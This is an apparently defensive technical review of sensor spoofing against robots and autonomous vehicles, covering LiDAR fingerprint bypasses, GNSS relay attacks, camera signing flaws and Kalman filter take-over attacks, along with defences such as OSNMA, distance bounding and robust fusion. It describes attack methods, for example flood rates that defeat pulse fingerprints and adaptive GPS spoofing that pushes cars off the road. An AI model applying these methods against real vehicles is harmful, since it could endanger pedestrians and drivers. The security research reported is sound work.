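An attacker who only wants to hide an object doesn't need precise timing either. In a high-frequency removal attack, the attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses stronger than the real echoes. The LiDAR then measures the false pulses instead of the echoes from a pedestrian, for example, and records random points where the pedestrian's outline should be. Sato and other researchers had earlier tested nine commercial LiDARs and found weaknesses in both older and newer models, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable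 to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*.

### Pulse pairs as fingerprints

Some newer LiDARs resist even this flood because they can recognise their own pulses. For each measurement, they send a pair of pulses separated by a random interval, and they accept an echo only if it consists of two pulses with the same interval. Manufacturers introduced this "fingerprint" to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another and have not published the details. Sato and colleagues measured varying intervals on two commercial models and relied on the manufacturer's documents for a third.

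Fingerprinting blocked most of the basic flood on two of these models, where the attack removed at most about 20% of the points. On the third, the Livox Mid-360, the same attack removed every point in the target area, which Sato and colleagues attribute to a less strict test.

False pairs can pass because a receiver has to tolerate small timing errors. As a simplified example, suppose the LiDAR accepts intervals within ±10 nanoseconds of the correct one, and the attacker floods it with evenly spaced pulses, 200 nanoseconds apart. Any two of those pulses are then separated by a multiple of 200 nanoseconds. If the correct interval is 350 nanoseconds, no false pair is close enough to pass, but if it is 395, two pulses 400 nanoseconds apart will pass.

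Each multiple of 200 thus has a zone around it, 20 nanoseconds wide, in which the attack succeeds. A random interval falls into one of these zones 20/200 = 10% of the time. For pulses T nanoseconds apart, the chance of a match is:

P = min(1, 20/T)

Pulses 40 nanoseconds apart match 50% of the time. If they are less than 20 nanoseconds apart, the zones overlap and the attack always succeeds. The calculation assumes that the LiDAR chooses all intervals in its range equally often, that it checks every possible pair, and that every false pulse is stronger than the real echo. Sato and colleagues use a formula of the same form and confirmed experimentally that a fast enough flood of false pulses gets past the fingerprint.

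In this simplified model, choosing intervals from a wider range doesn't help, because the zones repeat throughout that range. A third pulse with its own random interval would cut a 10% chance of a match to 1%, and a 50% chance to 25%, but it wouldn't help if the attacker's pulses were less than 20 nanoseconds apart. A narrower tolerance would force the attacker to send pulses even closer together, but it would also make the LiDAR reject more genuine echoes, because sloping surfaces stretch a pulse and noise shifts its apparent timing.

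### An attack designed for fingerprints

Heat limits how fast an attacker can send pulses. A laser that fires more often gets hotter and produces weaker pulses, which may then no longer overpower the real echoes. Sato and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that fires fastest only while the LiDAR is scanning the object the attacker wants to hide, which lets the laser cool the rest of the time. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the LiDAR is pointing, so random variations in pulse timing do not prevent the attack.

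The adaptive attack removed all the points in an area 20° wide and 16° high on one fingerprinted LiDAR, the Hesai AT128, and 96% on another, the Hesai XT32. In an outdoor test with the LiDAR and a car both stationary, it stopped the detection software from detecting the car at 12 metres, with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. Fingerprinting still limited how much an attacker could erase. Widening the attacked area to 60° reduced the share of points removed to 90% on the AT128 and 38% on the XT32.

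Sato and colleagues also tested both attacks on a closed road with a human driver. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the attacker's equipment. They used the basic flood against a Livox Horizon, which they do not list as fingerprinted, and the adaptive attack against the AT128. The table compares how often the detection software missed the pedestrian during attacks at 60 km/h with its miss rate in runs without an attack.

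| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, basic attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

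The basic attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away. A car needs that distance to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so one that relied on this LiDAR alone would probably have braked too late. In a separate test at 5 km/h, the Autoware car, which had an older LiDAR, drove into an inflatable car that the basic attack had hidden.

The evidence for the adaptive attack is weaker at close range. The attack hid the pedestrian every time from 70 to 40 metres. But between 30 and 20 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the test shows no effect there. The results were similar at the five lower speeds. Closer than 10 metres, the software did better under attack, which suggests something other than the attack was affecting these figures.

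Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to their equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's laser and so missed whole scans. They expect a more sensitive receiver or better software to fix this. Even with a gap in the attack, the car might not have much time to react. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 16.7 metres a second, so if it first detects a pedestrian at 30 metres, it has 0.6 seconds to start braking. Still, the road tests do not show that the adaptive attack can hide a pedestrian from a fingerprinted LiDAR all the way to the braking distance.

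### Adding pulse strength to the fingerprint

In October 2026, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, presented a LiDAR chip designed to check the strength of the pulses as well as their timing. The LiDAR varies both the interval Δt between the two pulses and the ratio r of their strengths. It accepts a returning pair with interval Δt̂ and ratio r̂ only if:

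|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε

τ and ε are the tolerances. Reflection preserves the ratio because both pulses travel the same path and hit the same object. A dark coat that returns only a small fraction of the light weakens both pulses equally, so a ratio of 5:3 stays 5:3. A dense flood of equally strong pulses may contain a match for every interval, but the strength ratio of any two pulses is 1:1.

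Nonaka and colleagues tested the idea indoors, with a pedestrian 40 metres away and the basic high-frequency attack. Every measurement failed without the strength test, but 73% of the point cloud survived when it was applied. They scanned the scene twice under attack, with the laser at two different strengths, and applied the test to the recorded data afterwards. The chip did not yet authenticate pulses as they arrived, so a single scan with the chip making the decisions might give a different figure.

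Even with the test, the attack destroyed 27% of the measurements. Rejecting false pulses is not enough if the LiDAR cannot read the genuine pair. For instance, if strong attack light saturates the receiver, both pulses appear equally strong and the LiDAR cannot measure the ratio it needs to recognise its own signal.

Nonaka and colleagues did not test their defence against an adaptive attacker, who could also vary the strength of the false pulses. Another simplified calculation assumes that a false pair with the right interval has a 10% chance of also having the right ratio. If ten such pairs arrive during one measurement, and their ratios are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A strength test with few distinguishable ratios might therefore offer much less protection than the first experiment suggests. A relay could pass even a very precise test,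 because its copies have the right interval and the right ratio. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that relays require other defences.

### Detecting a flood in the raw data

*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that does not alter the LiDAR's pulses. According to Nonaka and colleagues, it examines the frequency pattern of the LiDAR's raw timing data. An attacker's rapid, regular pulses produce a strong repeating pattern, whereas echoes from a street normally do not. An attacker who knew this could vary the spacing of the pulses to blur the pattern.

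The detector needs no extra laser light, but it can only raise an alarm. Nonaka and colleagues note that such a detector cannot restore an echo that attack pulses have replaced, so the robot could detect the attack but not whether a pedestrian was ahead. A fuller recording of the returning light can still contain the echo. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that used such recordings to reconstruct 92% of hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% while driving.

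Another obstacle is that commercial LiDARs typically do not provide the raw signals that the detector of Suzuki and colleagues requires, as *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) points out. For most existing devices, the manufacturer would have to add the detector or provide access to those signals.

### Eye safety, power and range

A longer sequence of pulses could carry a more complex fingerprint, but Sato and colleagues explain that doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser power over a given time, which could harm people's eyes. They attribute the simple fingerprints in today's LiDARs to this eye-safety limit.

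If the total light has to stay the same, each pulse must be weaker, which shortens the range. The echo from a surface wider than the beam weakens with the square of the distance, so dividing the light among n equal pulses divides the range by √n. In this simplified calculation, a LiDAR that could detect a wall at 200 metres with one pulse would reach 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. A receiver that combines the pulses could recover some of the lost range. Varying the pulses' strength also shortens the range, because the LiDAR must still be able to measure the weaker pulse accurately.

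The electronics appear to be a smaller obstacle. Nonaka and colleagues' chip digitises the signal only around the peak of a pulse, because meaningful pulses arrive less than 1% of the time. Its receiver circuits use 3.1 milliwatts per channel, 60% less than an earlier design. The prototype had a range of 120 metres for a surface that reflects 90% of the light and 50 metres for one that reflects 10%. Losses in the optics were the main limit on range.

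Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR is an alternative to sending more pulses. It emits a continuous beam whose frequency changes and mixes the returning light with a sample of that beam. Light from an unrelated laser does not combine with the sample in the same way, so the receiver is much less sensitive to it. Nonaka and colleagues say that FMCW has some built-in resistance to attack, but that its cost and complexity have held back its use in cars.

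## Can cryptography prove where a measurement came from?

Cryptography can prove which device produced a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot prove that the reading was right. On the delivery robot, it could support three separate claims:

- A Galileo satellite sent this navigation message.
- The robot's own camera took this picture.
- Nobody changed the picture on its way to the processor.

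All three can be true while an attacker is deceiving the robot. The camera can correctly sign a picture of a misleading poster, and an IMU can correctly sign a false rotation reading caused by sound acting on its transducer.

### Why nothing can authenticate the transducer's input

To authenticate a message, the sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks that the tag matches the message. Someone without the key can't compute a matching tag for a different message.

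Cryptographic authentication needs a sender with a key and a digital message. The physical event that a transducer measures, such as a turn at a street corner, has no key, and the signal is a varying voltage until the converter digitises it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen therefore write that the conversion from a physical quantity to an analogue signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

A sensor can compute an authentication tag only after the analog-to-digital converter has digitised the signal. By then, any false signal has merged with the true one, and the sensor computes a valid tag for their sum. Moving the cryptography into the sensor's own chip leaves less wiring exposed, but an attacker can still inject a false signal at the transducer, before the tag is computed. LiDARs with random pulse fingerprints partly avoid the problem by putting a secret into the light they send out.

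### Satellite messages with a tag now and a key later

Unlike a wall or a street corner, a satellite can hold a cryptographic key. Each navigation satellite broadcasts a message describing its orbit and clock, and a receiver calculates its position from several of these messages and the signals' arrival times. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, now authenticates its messages through a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA).

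A single shared key would be a poor choice for a broadcast. Every receiver would need it to check the tags, so anyone who extracted it from one receiver could forge messages for all the others. Public-key signatures avoid this, because the key that checks a signature cannot create one, but they use too much of the satellite's limited bandwidth to accompany every message. As European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* explains, the service adapts a protocol called TESLA, which uses ordinary secret keys but publishes each one after a delay:

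1. The satellite sends a message m and a tag computed from m and a key K, which is still secret.
2. The receiver stores both. It can't check the tag yet, but nobody outside Galileo can forge one either.
3. The satellite broadcasts K.
4. The receiver checks that K is genuine. Galileo's keys form a chain in which a one-way function F turns each key into the one before it: Kᵢ₋₁ = F(Kᵢ). The receiver applies F until it reaches a key that Galileo has signed with a public-key signature, as berthub.eu's *Galileo's Proposed Authentication Algorithm* describes. Nobody can feasibly run F in reverse to find the next key.
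5. The receiver computes the tag from m and K and compares it with the stored one.

A receiver must verify at least 40 bits of tag for each set of navigation data, according to an official notice in Cyprus Shipping News' *Updated documentation and cryptographic material* (2024). A random 40-bit guess is right about once in a trillion attempts.

Once K is public, anyone can use it to compute valid tags, so the receiver must be sure that a message arrived before its key was released. Suppose a satellite sends a message at 12:00:00 and its key at 12:00:30. At 12:00:40 an attacker uses the key to tag a forged message and labels it 12:00:00. A receiver whose clock is correct rejects the forgery as 40 seconds late, but one whose clock is 40 seconds slow accepts it.

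The receiver therefore needs a clock that it did not set from the signals it is checking. OSNMA tolerates a clock error of 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the operating mode. A cheap quartz clock that loses a second a day will be 30 seconds slow after a month without correction. If the robot corrects its clock over the internet, an attacker may be able to falsify that time instead.

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph, the device that records driving times, with OSNMA built in. OSNMA lets a receiver identify navigation data that it cannot authenticate, but the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming.

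GPS had no equivalent open service when OSNMA started. According to RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025), a US advisory board had recommended a similar service, called HARS, for receivers with an internet connection, but it did not yet exist. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has designed a scheme called Chimera, which would authenticate GPS's ranging signal as well as its messages. The Galileo programme plans to broadcast authentication data for GPS messages, so a receiver that uses both systems could eventually use Galileo's data to check GPS messages.

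### What a rebroadcast signal can still do

OSNMA authenticates the message a satellite sends, but a receiver's calculated position also depends on when the signal arrives. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with the messages, tags and keys intact. If the attacker rebroadcasts everything one antenna picks up, the robot calculates the position of that antenna instead of its own. Delaying some satellites' signals more than others shifts the calculated position away from that antenna.

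OSNMA's clock check won't catch a signal delayed by a few microseconds, because it tolerates clock errors of at least 30 seconds. A radio signal travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so that delay is enough to shift the robot's calculated position to another street. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) reports that an attacker who can get the receiver to satisfy the time condition can pass the authentication with replayed or forged signals.

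Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service will authenticate the ranging signal itself. That should make it much harder to generate a convincing signal from scratch, but a relay repeats the authenticated signal along with everything else it receives.

### From the image sensor to the processor

Camera data stays inside the robot, so the designer controls both the sender and the receiver and can protect each stage between them.

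| Protection | Attacker it stops | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Signature made in the image sensor | Someone who alters or replaces the picture after the sensor | A signing step for each picture, and a key and certificate for each sensor |
| Protected link | Someone who alters data on the cable or swaps the camera for a fake | Tags on the data and a handshake at start-up |
| Secure boot | Someone who has replaced the stored software | A check each time the device starts |
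| Isolated execution | Malware in the main operating system | A separate protected environment, and transfers in and out of it |
| Remote attestation | Someone who passes off altered software as the approved version | An exchange of messages and an up-to-date list of approved versions |

The MIPI Alliance, an industry body that writes interface standards, has published camera security specifications for CSI-2, the most common cable connection between image sensors and processors in cars. The sensor and processor authenticate each other, and the sensor then adds tags to its image data. *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes an option that uses only tags, for sensors with little spare hardware, and a faster one with optional encryption.

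If radio interference corrupts a frame on the cable, the tag no longer matches and the robot can discard the frame. A missing picture is usually easier to handle safely than a false one. Designers can reduce power use and heat by tagging only parts of each frame, but an attacker who knows which parts are tagged can then alter the rest without detection.

Commands sent to the sensor also need protection, because they determine how it measures. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) cites an attack that injected commands into drones and changed their sensors' operating modes and sampling rates. In December 2025, the MIPI Alliance released a specification for protecting the camera's control channel. Security also adds to start-up time. The Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* announced an optional mode for 2026 that halves the number of handshake operations before secure video can start.

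These tags let the robot verify that a measurement came from its sensor, but they don't prove this to an outsider. The sensor and the processor share a key, so either could have made the tag, and an insurer investigating a crash could not tell which. *Signing Right Away* (2025) therefore describes the MIPI guarantee as holding within a closed system. A public-key signature from the sensor would let both the robot and the insurer verify the source.

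### What protected readings cost

Noori and Shepherd measured the overhead of protecting an accelerometer's readings as they pass through a small processor. In their design, trusted software configures the accelerometer, and a dedicated circuit then controls it until the next restart. During that time, no program can read the sensor directly or change its settings. The circuit encrypts and tags each reading, and a new processor instruction releases the reading only if its tag is valid and its sequence number is higher than the last. After a restart, readings recorded before it fail this check.

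Each reading took 51.9 microseconds to arrive. If the delivery robot's IMU takes 1,000 samples a second, that is about 5% of the time between samples. The system could process 19,015 readings a second, slightly more than an unprotected version that relied on driver software to operate the sensor. Each four-byte reading grew to 24 bytes, and estimated power use rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts. The researchers built the prototype on a reconfigurable chip, and a purpose-built chip would probably use less power.

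A quarter of a watt is little power for a robot with motors, though it could matter for a battery-powered sensor that has to last a year. Protection begins only at the dedicated circuit. Noori and Shepherd trust the accelerometer and the wires that connect it to that circuit, and they exclude physical attacks and any manipulation of the motion being measured. The sequence numbers also prove only the order of the readings. An attacker can hold a reading back and deliver it late, so the robot needs a separate limit on how long it will wait.

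### Secure boot, isolation and attestation

The processor that receives the data has to run the right software. In secure boot, a small program that nobody can alter checks the next piece of software before starting it. In Apple devices, for example, permanent code in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, checks the hash and signature of the Enclave's operating system. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. If the signature is invalid, the Enclave stays unusable until the next reset. Secure boot stops an attacker who has replaced the stored software, but not one who exploits a bug in genuine software after it has started.

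Isolated execution limits the damage from such a bug by running sensitive code, such as a camera driver, where the main operating system can't read or change its memory. This protection depends on correct configuration. Noori and Shepherd describe a flaw in Qualcomm's isolated environment that let one trusted program read data from a sensor connection that another had opened. On some NXP chips, insecure settings let ordinary software bypass the memory protection altogether.

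Remote attestation lets an outsider, such as the robot's operator, check what software a device is running. The device computes a hash of its software and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The operator then compares the hash with a list of approved versions, which identifies the program but doesn't show what it does.

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrated the gap with two image-processing servers. Both ran approved software, passed the same attestation checks and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs, but one also secretly kept data from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly. The researchers had approved both programs themselves, so the experiment shows a limit of attestation, not a break in any real system. The same limit applies to an approved camera driver with a bug.

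### When a genuine camera signs a false picture

Nikon had this kind of problem in 2025. On 27 August it released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording a picture's origin and edits. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, which a certificate from an approved authority confirms.

Nikon confirmed "a technical issue" with the signing function on 4 September and suspended the service. It later told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had loaded onto cameras and that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of origin. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email at length.

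Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the fault, described how it worked, which Nikon did not do in its email. The camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several images into one, accepted an image that the camera had not taken, and the camera signed the result. Horshack first used a picture from a camera without a certificate, and later got the Z6III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. He did not need to steal a key or break the signature. The camera was genuine and ran Nikon's own software, so secure boot and attestation would presumably have found nothing wrong.

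Withdrawing the certificates did not fully solve the problem either. A camera that stayed offline kept its certificate and could go on signing. The available verification tools did not check for withdrawn certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his forgeries failed it. A robot that accepts signed data from other machines would need to check for withdrawn certificates and have a policy for when it is offline. Nikon's service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

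Signing earlier in the chain would have prevented this failure. In September 2026, Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image, an optional iPhone camera mode in which the image sensor itself signs the raw pixels. According to Husain and Nguyen, each sensor generates its own key pair during manufacturing and never releases the private key. The Secure Enclave then signs a hash of the sensor's signature together with details from the camera, tying the picture to one phone. If software swapped the pixels afterwards, the sensor's signature would no longer match them.

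Raw pixels have to be processed into a viewable photograph, and every step changes the data that the sensor signed. Apple therefore uploads the raw picture to its own servers, which check the signatures, process the picture and sign the result. A robot that has to react within a fraction of a second could hardly wait for a server, so it would have to process the pixels in its own isolated environment or give its model the raw pixels.

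Apple's timestamps are also better suited to photographic evidence than to robots, which need to confirm that a frame is less than a second old. According to passages reproduced in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), the phone fetches a signed timestamp about every 15 minutes and another after the picture, and Apple guarantees only that the picture was taken between the two.

Developers soon pointed out that a phone could still sign a photograph of a screen, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject is three-dimensional or a flat display. This helps against screens but not against scenes staged with real objects, which are also three-dimensional.

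### Timing the round trip

A relay can defeat an otherwise sound authentication scheme because it passes on genuine messages unchanged. Thieves have used relays to steal cars with keyless entry. They send the car's random challenge by radio to a key inside the owner's house and send the key's answer back. Because the answer is genuine, the car unlocks even though the key is not nearby.

Distance bounding removes that assumption by timing the exchange. If the answer arrives after a time t and the key needs a known time p to produce it, the key's distance d cannot exceed:

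d ≤ c(t − p)/2

This is the LiDAR's distance formula with the key's own delay, p, subtracted. A relay can't carry the signal faster than light, so it can't make the key look closer than it is. A car that unlocks only for keys within two metres allows about 13 nanoseconds for the round trip, not counting p, while the round trip to a key 30 metres away takes about 200 nanoseconds.

The timing has to be precise, because an error of one nanosecond in t changes the distance by 15 centimetres. Newer car keys therefore use ultra-wideband radio, whose pulses last only a nanosecond or two, so the receiver can determine their arrival time accurately. The key's own delay, p, must be known just as precisely, since an uncertainty of one microsecond would make the distance uncertain by 150 metres.

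The answer must also be unpredictable, or an attacker close to the car could send it early. A subtler weakness is how the receiver times a pulse's arrival. The direct signal is often weaker than its reflections from walls and other cars, so the receiver looks for a faint pulse ahead of the strong ones. An attacker may be able to fake one by adding radio energy just before the genuine signal. The receiver must check that early pulses also match the secret pattern to resist this, which makes it more likely to miss a genuine but weak signal.

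Distance bounding gives only an upper limit on distance, since an attacker can always delay an answer to make the key seem further away. It therefore suits cases where closeness is a reason for trust. The delivery robot could use it to confirm that it has reached its own charging station, or that the person giving orders is standing beside the robot with the operator's badge.

A robot can't verify its distance from a kerb or a pedestrian by timing a cryptographic exchange, because neither holds a key. It also can't time a round trip to a GNSS satellite, because its receiver only listens. To find out whether a genuine satellite signal has been relayed, the robot has to compare its GNSS position with what its other sensors report.

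## How many sensors can be false before the agent is deceived?

At best, an agent can work out the truth when fewer than half of its sensors are false. Many agents tolerate far fewer, because their fusion software relies on some sensors more than others and one false sensor can outweigh the rest. Some attacks also reach several sensors at once.

### Keeping the values that most sensors share

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a rule for combining sensors that measure the same quantity. Each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of n sensors are false, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The agent therefore finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f intervals, and its answer is the range between them.

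Suppose the delivery robot has three sensors that measure its distance from a wall, and at most one is false. Sensor A reports 9.8 to 10.2 metres and sensor B reports 10.0 to 10.4 metres, both correctly. The answer then depends on sensor C:

| Sensor C reports | Answer | Does C stand out as false? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0 to 14.4 m | 10.0 to 10.2 m | Yes |
| 10.15 to 10.55 m | 10.0 to 10.4 m | No |
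| 10.40 to 10.80 m | 10.0 to 10.4 m | No |
| 10.41 to 10.81 m | 10.0 to 10.2 m | Yes |

A reading that is wrong by four metres does no harm, because it overlaps no other sensor's interval. The subtler false reading in the second row overlaps both genuine intervals, which doubles the width of the answer and leaves no outlier to reject. The damage is limited because any value that two sensors share must lie in at least one genuine interval. The answer is less precise but still contains the true distance. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) confirmed this guarantee with a computer-checked proof.

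Between the last two rows, C's reading moves by one centimetre but the upper end of the answer jumps by 20, which is a problem for a controller that uses the answer. Rushby generally prefers a later rule, by Schmid and Schossmaier, whose answer changes only a little when the readings change a little.

Two false sensors that agree with each other defeat the rule. If B reports 14.1 to 14.5 metres and C reports 14.0 to 14.4, the answer is 14.1 to 14.4, and the robot rejects A, its only genuine sensor. Allowing for two false sensors doesn't help, because the robot must then keep everything from 9.8 to 14.5 metres. The robot needs at least five sensors to tolerate two false ones and still get a useful answer.

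Even if only one sensor is false, the robot can't always tell which. Suppose the three intervals are 9.7 to 10.1, 10.0 to 10.4 and 10.3 to 10.7 metres. The first and last don't overlap, so one of them must be false, but the middle one overlaps both.

A false sensor might also report a very wide interval. If C reports 5 to 15 metres, the answer becomes 9.8 to 10.4, which is wider than either genuine interval. The robot can reject C if it knows how wide C's intervals should be. Otherwise, Marzullo's guarantee of accuracy requires four sensors if one is false, or 3f + 1 sensors if f are false. In a simulation with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty.

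### Sensors that measure different things

Most of the delivery robot's sensors do not measure the same quantity. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors such a system can tolerate. They describe it with two equations:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the state at time t, such as the robot's position and speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each sensor should report. The attack e(t) is zero for genuine sensors and can take any value for false ones.

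A system is observable if its sensor readings over several steps completely determine its state. For a robot on a straight path, one position sensor is enough, because two successive positions also give the speed. A speed sensor alone would leave the robot's position unknown.

Without noise, the agent can recover the state despite any s false sensors if and only if the system stays observable when any 2s sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) states this condition, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends it to a class of non-linear systems.

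The number is 2s because an attacker who controls s sensors can make two different states fit the readings equally well. Suppose the sensors cannot distinguish state a from state b once some 2s of them are removed. If the true state is a, the attacker can make half of those 2s sensors report b. The agent then cannot tell whether the state is a and that half is false, or the state is b and the other half is false.

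The total number of sensors therefore doesn't determine how many can be false before the agent is deceived. A robot with three position sensors can tolerate a false one, but a robot with two position sensors and three speed sensors can't tolerate a false position sensor. If one position sensor reports 10 metres and the other 15, the robot can't use its speed sensors to tell which is right.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that the limit is always less than half of the sensors, and that for almost all choices of the numbers in A and C it is the largest whole number below half. Robots are more likely to be exceptions than systems with randomly chosen numbers, because many of a robot's sensors respond to only one part of the state.

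*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) gives a weaker condition, under which recovery is possible even if half or more of the sensors are false. When the set of false sensors is fixed, its argument allows at most s false sensors in total across both explanations. The attack above uses a different set of s sensors in each explanation, so the new result does not seem to help an agent that doesn't know which sensors to suspect.

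Noise weakens the guarantee. If a position sensor is normally wrong by up to 20 centimetres, an attacker may be able to shift its reading by 10 centimetres without creating a contradiction. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) therefore limits detection to attacks that make the estimate noticeably worse.

Computing time matters more for large systems than for a single robot. The exact method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the readings. A computer can quickly check all 792 possible sets of five among 12 sensors, but with 50 sensors there are more than ten billion possible sets of ten. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) uses a logic solver to search more efficiently, and *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) identifies a class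 of systems that do not require an exhaustive search.

Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of false sensors. When several sensors measure the same distance, its estimate is the median. If three sensors report 10.0, 10.2 and 14.2 metres, the median is 10.2, while the average is about 11.5. In more complicated systems, the faster method may tolerate fewer false sensors than the exact one.

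The theorem also assumes that the same sensors stay false throughout. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by saying that an attacker needs much longer to take over a sensor than the agent needs to estimate its state. That is reasonable for hacked sensors but less so for a laser, which an attacker can swing from one camera to another. Marzullo's rule has a similar limit, because every sensor that is false at any point while the robot collects one set of readings counts towards f.

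### How one sensor can dominate a Kalman filter

Most vehicles use a Kalman filter instead of searching for false sensors in this way. The filter predicts the vehicle's position from the IMU and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) reports that 14 of 18 papers on vehicle and robot localisation from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used a Kalman filter.

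For a single coordinate, the correction is:

new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R)

The prediction x has variance P, and the measurement z has variance R. Each variance is the square of the typical error. When P is large, the prediction is less certain, so the filter gives more weight to the measurement.

A separate test rejects outliers. It usually discards a measurement if (z − x)²/(P + R) is greater than 3.841. But an unsure filter also accepts larger differences, as this calculation shows for a false GNSS position with a stated error of 10 centimetres:

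| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the prediction | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| Share of the difference adopted (K) | 50% | 90% |
| Largest difference accepted | 28 cm | 62 cm |
| Largest shift from one false position | 14 cm | 56 cm |

When the filter is three times less certain, one false position can move its estimate four times as far. If the estimate moves far enough, the filter rejects the correct LiDAR position as an outlier and follows the false GNSS position alone. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect.

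Researchers studied the fusion software of Baidu's Apollo, a self-driving system used by robotaxis in China. The software estimates the car's position by combining GPS, an IMU and a LiDAR that matches its scans to a detailed map, and its normal error is about 5 centimetres. The researchers first searched for the most damaging false GPS positions over periods of ten seconds. In noise-free simulated data, they could not shift the estimate by more than 7.6 centimetres, because five LiDAR positions arrived between consecutive GPS positions and corrected the error.

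Data from a real four-minute drive gave a different result. In 76% of the ten-second periods, the researchers still couldn't shift the estimate by the 90 centimetres needed to push a car off a local road, but in 14% they shifted it by more than two metres. Ordinary sensor noise made these larger shifts possible, and they mostly occurred when the filter or the LiDAR's map matching was highly uncertain.

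An attacker can infer the filter's uncertainty by following the car and watching how it responds to the false GPS signal. Shen and colleagues tested an attack that waits for signs of high uncertainty before it increases the GPS error. On six recorded drives, an attacker with two minutes could push the car off the road from at least 97% of starting times, and into the opposite lane from at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average.

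Fusion usually stopped cruder attacks. On the Apollo recording, random false positions pushed the car off the road in only 3.7% of cases, and increasing the error without waiting for a good moment did so in 10.1%. Two other Kalman filters, designed for general robotics, gave much less protection. The random attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against either of them, probably because their estimates were already wrong by one or two metres without an attack.

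The researchers calculated the highest success rates using the attack settings that worked best on each recording. When the attacker had to choose settings in advance, average success fell to 84.2% for the off-road attack and 80.7% for the wrong-way attack. The researchers inserted false positions into recorded data rather than transmitting false signals to a moving car. Adding realistic spoofing errors or the car's steering response changed the results by less than 4%. These tests are strong evidence of a flaw in the fusion software, but weaker evidence of how often an attack on the road would succeed.

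### False attitude readings and newer tests

Drones use similar filters to estimate their attitude, meaning how far they tilt and which way they face. *Sensor CON-Fusion* (Nashimoto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) attacked a Kalman filter that combined an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, which senses the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The attack combined sound and electromagnetic interference so that the false readings were consistent with one another.

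According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, Nashimoto and colleagues controlled all three attitude angles at once in simulation. With real sensors, they got one angle wrong and the false attitude did not last long. Fusion thus made the attack harder to sustain but did not prevent it. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) draws a similar conclusion from this and other studies.

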